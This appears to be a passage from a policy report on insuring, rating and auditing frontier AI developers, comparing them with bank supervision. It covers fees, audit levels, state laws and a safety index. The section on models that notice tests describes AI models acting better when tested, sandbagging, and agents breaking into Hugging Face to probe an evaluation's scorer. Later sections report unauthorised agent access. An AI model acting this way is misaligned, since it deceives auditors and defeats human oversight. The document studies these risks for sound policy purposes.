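For example, the survey might ask whether a certain disaster has more than a 0.1 percent chance of happening this year. If 30 percent say yes, but respondents predicted that only 20 percent would, a yes scores ln(30 ÷ 20), or 0.41, and a no scores ln(70 ÷ 80), or −0.13. The method relies on people's tendency to think their own view is more common than others think it is. An expert who believes the danger is high will expect others to underestimate how many people agree with her, so she expects to score best by saying what she believes.

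This reasoning depends on most other people answering honestly and on nobody gaining much by lying. But a developer gains by lying, because low estimates reduce its fee. If an honest answer adds $5 million to the fee and the reward for a good score is $50,000, the developer will probably lie. Trout suggests paying far more, or ignoring a developer's answers when the agency calculates that developer's own fee. Under the second option, a developer could still exaggerate the danger to raise its competitors' fees. He would also fine collusion heavily and have independent experts far outnumber the developers. Outnumbering the developers protects the survey from lies, but it also gives less weight to the inside knowledge the survey was meant to collect.

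The fee also has to reward safety. Trout criticises US nuclear indemnity fees, which depended on a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to take more care once they had designed the plant. Yet he recommends a fee that rises with the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If nothing else affected the fee, two developers with equally large models would pay the same, even if one had much better safeguards.

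The survey could avoid this by covering safeguards as well as size. For instance, experts could estimate the chance of a disaster with and without the developer testing the model for weapons knowledge before release. But somebody would have to check that the developer ran the tests. Trout wants to rely on inspections as little as possible, partly to save money and protect developers' secrets, but it is hard to see how the fee could reward good conduct without them.

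The fees would also help pay for safety research, and the government would add money to projects that several developers support. Under the formula Trout suggests, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If three developers give $1 million each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1)², or $9 million, of which the government pays $6 million. If a single developer gives $3 million, the government adds nothing. This encourages developers to fund research that would help all of them, but it also gives a single developer a reason to pose as three so that its project gets the extra $6 million.

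### The price of a $10 billion indemnity

Suppose the state promises to pay $10 billion if a developer's model causes a disaster of at least that size. Experts' estimates of the annual chance of such a disaster are 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent. Suppose also that an audit can show that a careful developer is 30 percent less likely to cause the disaster, and that the state reduces its fee to match.

| Annual chance of the disaster | Average annual cost to the state | Fee with the discount | Value of the discount |
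|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1m | $0.7m | $0.3m |
| 0.1% | $10m | $7m | $3m |
| 1% | $100m | $70m | $30m |

The fee for an ordinary developer could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million, while good conduct changes it by less than a third. Even the state's method of combining the experts' estimates affects the fee more than the audit does. Using the middle estimate gives a fee of $10 million, while using the average of the three, 0.37 percent, gives $37 million.

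A percentage discount can be fair even when the basic fee is wrong, because a developer that poses 30 percent less risk should pay 30 percent less whatever the fee is. But developers respond to the amount they save in dollars. Suppose the state sets the basic fee at $10 million a year, and the safeguards that earn a 30 percent discount cost $5 million a year. The developer would save only $3 million, so it wouldn't buy the safeguards. If the true chance of a $10 billion disaster was 1 percent a year, those safeguards would have prevented $30 million of losses a year on average.

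Experience would correct the estimates very slowly. Ten developers would have about a 90 percent chance of running for ten years without a disaster if the annual risk were 0.1 percent each, and about a 37 percent chance if it were 1 percent. After such a disaster-free decade, a state that had started with equal confidence in the three estimates would reduce its fee only from $37 million to about $21 million. The FDIC, by contrast, could compare the accounts of the many banks that failed in the 1980s with those of the survivors.

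The state could rely less on its own estimate by making the developer pay the first $1 billion of any loss. This would cost the developer an average of $100,000 a year if the annual chance of a disaster was 0.01 percent and $10 million if it was 1 percent, so the cost would rise with the true risk even if the state didn't know it. The capital requirement for the gambling bank worked similarly. The state would still have to ensure that the developer had $1 billion if a disaster happened. If it did this by requiring private insurance, the insurer would face the same pricing problem with a tenth of the money at stake.

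## Can an AI developer be rated as a bank is?

A state that offers AI developers compute, legal protection or an indemnity needs someone to judge how safe each developer is. Examiners can do this for banks because they have a legal right to see the records, enough staff to read them, accounts in a standard form, many past failures to learn from, and the power to make a bank change. People who assess AI developers have only some of these advantages. They can often tell whether a developer follows its own rules, but they can't yet tell how likely it is to cause a disaster, and a fair premium depends on that likelihood.

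### Access, staff and accounts

Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that governments should supervise developers much as they supervise banks. Supervisors' two main powers would be to collect information that isn't public, for example by reading internal documents, interviewing staff and observing meetings, and to use their own judgment about how to respond. To secure this access, Wills would ban anyone from training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accept supervision. A speech on the website of BIS, an organisation of central banks, notes that some elements of bank supervision have begun to spread to energy and water in Britain.

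At present, outsiders mostly need an AI developer's consent to assess it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. A bank examiner working on these terms might see only the loan files the bank chose to show.

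Staffing looks more manageable. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest banking groups, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay counts only three to six US companies at the AI frontier. Six teams of 20 would be 120 people. At $500,000 per person, they would cost $60 million a year, less than 0.01 percent of what the largest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026.

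Hiring the right people would be harder, since developers can pay far more than governments. Supervisors who hope for a job at the company may go easy on it, and so may those who spend years with its staff and come to share their views. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The LessWrong essay argues that working on site matters less than the right to demand information, because British bank supervisors mostly work outside the banks.

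The biggest gap is that AI developers have no common reporting format or agreed measures of risk. Every US bank reports its overdue loans in the same format each quarter, so the FDIC can put the figures into a formula. Banks also have agreed measures such as value at risk, the loss that a set of investments should not exceed on, say, 99 days out of 100. Two AI developers can both test whether their models help people make weapons, but use different questions and thresholds for danger.

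The essay argues that this strengthens the case for flexible supervision, because nobody knows enough to write good fixed rules. That seems right for supervision, but a premium has to be based on a number, and supervisors can't supply one if they can ask good questions but can't score the answers.

### Power to act

Wills wants supervisors to be able to delay a release, require changes to a model and, in extreme cases, revoke a developer's licence. These powers would give them roughly the same leverage as bank supervisors. He also lists the dangers of so much discretion, including arbitrary decisions and uncertainty about how to comply. In the abstract of his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he says that supervisors often use their power effectively even though they sometimes face little oversight themselves.

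*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that the comparison with bank supervision fails across national borders, because a developer ordered to stop years of work can withdraw from an agreement, restructure or move the work to another country. The paper therefore proposes that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of money, insurance and compute. These private gates, added to the public ones, could work across borders if the main suppliers cooperated, but a cloud provider that refused an unsupervised developer would lose the business to one that accepted it.

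*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) is more favorable to the analogy. It proposes buffers like those banks must hold, for risks that build up at several developers at once. But regulators could use decades of data on loan losses to help set the size of bank buffers, and AI has no comparable record.

### Who inspects developers now

Several schemes already do part of an examiner's work, or soon will.

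| Scheme | What it inspects | Who pays | Whether the results bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Companies' safety conduct in six areas | The institute that publishes it | No |
| AI Assurance Levels | One system, or the whole company at higher levels | Usually the developer, but someone else at the two highest levels | Only if a law, contract or insurer requires it |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Whether a developer follows the law and its own safety framework | The developer | Fines for violations |
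| California's registry, from 2029 | The auditors | The auditors, through fees | An auditor can lose its registration |
| White House accord | Whether internal controls work | Presumably the developer | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Work inside the developer | Presumably the developer | No |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks most like a familiar rating. In July 2026 the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies using 37 indicators.

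| Company | Score | Grade | Previous grade | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | None | F |

A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points. If a C+ had been the condition for public computing power, OpenAI would have lost access over a difference that no reviewer could defend. The overall scores are close to an average of the six area grades, so Anthropic's B+ for sharing information helps offset its D+ for existential safety. A bank examiner can refuse to let a good score offset a dangerous one. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores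 don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The dates in the table are estimates from January 2026, and most are conditional on someone paying for the necessary research.

| Level | What auditors can see | Estimated cost | What they could still miss | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One system through its interface, plus a few documents, typically for some weeks | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Now |
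| 2 | Internal records, staff and parts of several systems, for months | $1 million or more | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Everything, for several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Everything, with hardware checks designed to catch cheating | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

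Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced developers. A level 3 audit could find with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor, so a high level doesn't mean that the developer is safe. A gate would have to specify both the level of the audit and the result it requires.

### Audit laws and pledges

Illinois was the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the law on July 6, 2026. California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't require such audits (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

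The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which includes one chamber's amendments, requires developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, although the developer can forbid copying and insist that the auditor read them on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report.

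The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which mainly requires the developer to write a safety framework and follow it. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds, as if a bank could decide which of its loans counted as bad. A developer that sets lax thresholds and always meets them can therefore get a better report than one that sets strict thresholds and sometimes falls short.

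A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002 percent of that revenue. Illinois also charges large developers for the cost of running the scheme, but the text doesn't tie any developer's share to its risk.

California's law regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may check compliance with the state's AI laws from January 2029, and the registry must state that California doesn't endorse them. SB 813, signed at the same time, covers auditors that the state does designate. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited and must describe anything it couldn't assess. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or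 accepting one only while they take part in the audit, so the prospect of a later job could still influence them.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 calls for six companies to have an outside auditor or evaluator check their controls. The outsider reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord sets no common test method and names no common auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

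Earlier that month Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators who see the work every day could notice problems that an annual audit would miss. But each company can end the arrangement at any time. Reviewers for the safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

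### Models that notice the test

An AI model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave better during the test, whereas a loan's performance doesn't change because an examiner is reading the file. *Who Can Say No?* counts this among the ways AI breaks older methods of checking, because the system being inspected can read the check and plan around it.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2 percent of the tasks that give it the opportunity. An auditor who runs 300 such tasks would almost certainly see it at least once. Now suppose the model is just as dangerous in use but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. The auditor would see the problem in only 0.2 percent of tests, and would have about a 55 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong in all 300.

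The model can also target the test. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and concluded in August that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

In a Level 2 audit, the auditors would use access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. They would also check that the model they tested is the one the public is using. Level 1 audits rely on standard tests through the model's ordinary interface, so they give much weaker protection against a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

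### Results that go out of date

A bank rating in the late 1980s predicted failure well for about six months. An AI audit can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", according to Brundage and colleagues, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

For example, a developer might replace its main model every three months. If an auditor tests the current model in January, customers will be using a different one by April. An annual audit like the one in Illinois would cover the model in use for only a quarter of the year.

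Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. This would keep the audit accurate, but a level 2 audit takes months, so the developer in the example could lose its state support every time it improved its model. The obvious compromise is for auditors to examine security, management and incident handling once a year, since these change more slowly than models, and to run shorter tests on every new model. Conduct would then count for more than it does in a bank's rating, because the findings about it would stay valid when the model changed.

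Tests before a release can also come too late. The LessWrong essay predicts that the most serious future risks will arise while developers use their newest models internally, particularly for AI research. The Illinois text requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of such risks to the state every three months, unless they propose another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the closest equivalent to a bank's quarterly report, though they have no standard format.

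### The 2026 incidents as loss data

Even an accurate and current conduct score would be useful for pricing only if developers with better scores caused less harm, which nobody has shown yet. The 2026 incidents, in which developers' AI agents reached outside systems without permission, are the first real evidence that could be used to test this.

Mascellino mentions four cases of unauthorised access involving Anthropic's models, as well as incidents at Meta and OpenAI. These three companies held the first, second and fourth places in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. The attack on Hugging Face began within a week of the index's publication.

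The companies with good grades probably have more recorded incidents because they build some of the most capable agents, run them more often, and look harder for trouble or admit it more readily. Banks differ in these ways too, but their losses eventually show up in the accounts whether or not managers were looking for them.

To compare developers, an insurer would at least need to know how much each one uses its agents. Suppose one developer reports four incidents in 200 million agent tasks and another reports one in 20 million. The second reports a quarter as many incidents, but its rate is two and a half times as high. If it also monitors its agents less closely, the real difference in rates is larger.

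The new laws may not collect the necessary data. Under the Illinois text, developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other damage counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. If an agent broke into another company and did $20 million of damage, its developer would generally not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Insurers learn mostly from frequent small losses, which this definition leaves out.

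There are also very few developers to compare. If three safe developers each had a 10 percent chance of a serious incident in any year, and three risky ones each had a 20 percent chance, there would be about a 30 percent chance that the safe group had at least as many incidents as the risky group over five years. Several years of incident records might therefore not be enough to distinguish a good rating from a useless one.

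### One developer, three designs

Suppose the $10 billion state indemnity from the earlier example would be worth $100 million a year to a developer. An auditor scores the developer's safety conduct from 0 to 100. The developer deserves a 72, but the audit's error has a standard deviation of 5 points.

Under a pass mark, the state gives the indemnity free to any developer that scores at least 70. This developer deserves to pass but would fail about one time in three. Another developer that deserved only a 66 would pass about one time in five.

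To choose the pass mark, the state has to know what score makes a developer safe enough, but it has the advantage of not needing to know the exact chance of a disaster. However, because $100 million depends on a single point, the developer has a strong reason to raise its score. If it spends $5 million on coaching its staff and tidying its documents, and this adds 5 points without making anything safer, its chance of passing rises from 66 to 92 percent. That is worth $26 million a year on average. The developer could also threaten to leave the country, or argue that failing it would damage the national interest. Under that pressure, an official might well award a missing point, just as a bank examiner might give a bank a 3 rather than a worse rating.

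With **a price that rises with risk**, the state offers every developer the indemnity but charges less for a higher score. An error of a few points then changes a developer's bill slightly, and the developer keeps the indemnity. But the state has to know how much each point is worth. Suppose a genuine improvement of 5 points reduces the chance of a disaster by a tenth. As with the 30 percent discount in the earlier example, the saving depends on the estimated risk. It is $1 million a year if the annual chance of a disaster is 0.1 percent, and $10 million if it is 1 percent.

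For $1 million, the developer would buy neither a real safeguard costing $3 million nor coaching costing $5 million. For $10 million, both would be worth buying. An incentive large enough to pay for real safety also pays for the appearance of it, unless auditors can tell the two apart.

The state could also raise the fee after each incident, as motor insurers do after an accident. The fee would then depend partly on actual events, which are harder to fake than documents. But a developer that monitors its agents badly would find fewer incidents and pay less.

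Under a **discount for verified steps**, the state would charge every developer $10 million a year and deduct fixed amounts for steps an outsider can check. For instance, it could deduct $1 million for promptly reporting all incidents, including small ones, and $2 million for accepting a level 2 audit. The FDIC's proposed discount for banks that can quickly fill a data room works similarly.

The auditor only has to confirm that the developer took the step, so nobody has to turn the developer's whole safety record into one number. The state still has to choose the size of the discount. If the annual chance of a disaster is 0.1 percent, the $2 million is justified if the audit reduces that chance by a fifth. If it is 1 percent, a reduction of one-fiftieth is enough. If it is 0.01 percent, the state's average cost is only $1 million a year, and no audit could save it $2 million. But if the state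 gets this wrong, it loses at most $3 million a year per developer in discounts.

The developer can cheat by taking the step in name only. It could steer the auditors towards its best-run teams, or promise to report every incident and then avoid looking for any. A drill would make the second trick harder. The auditor could secretly stage ten harmless escapes by an AI agent and give the discount only if the developer reported at least seven. A developer whose monitoring caught 80 percent of such events would pass about 88 percent of the time, while one that caught 40 percent would pass about 5 percent. The drill would have to change each year, because staff could learn to recognise the staged escapes, as models learn to recognise tests.

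A discount also does little to persuade a developer that expects a bad report to accept an audit. The developer could refuse, as it could with California's voluntary audits, and pay the extra $2 million. The state would then have to decide whether to keep insuring it without an audit.
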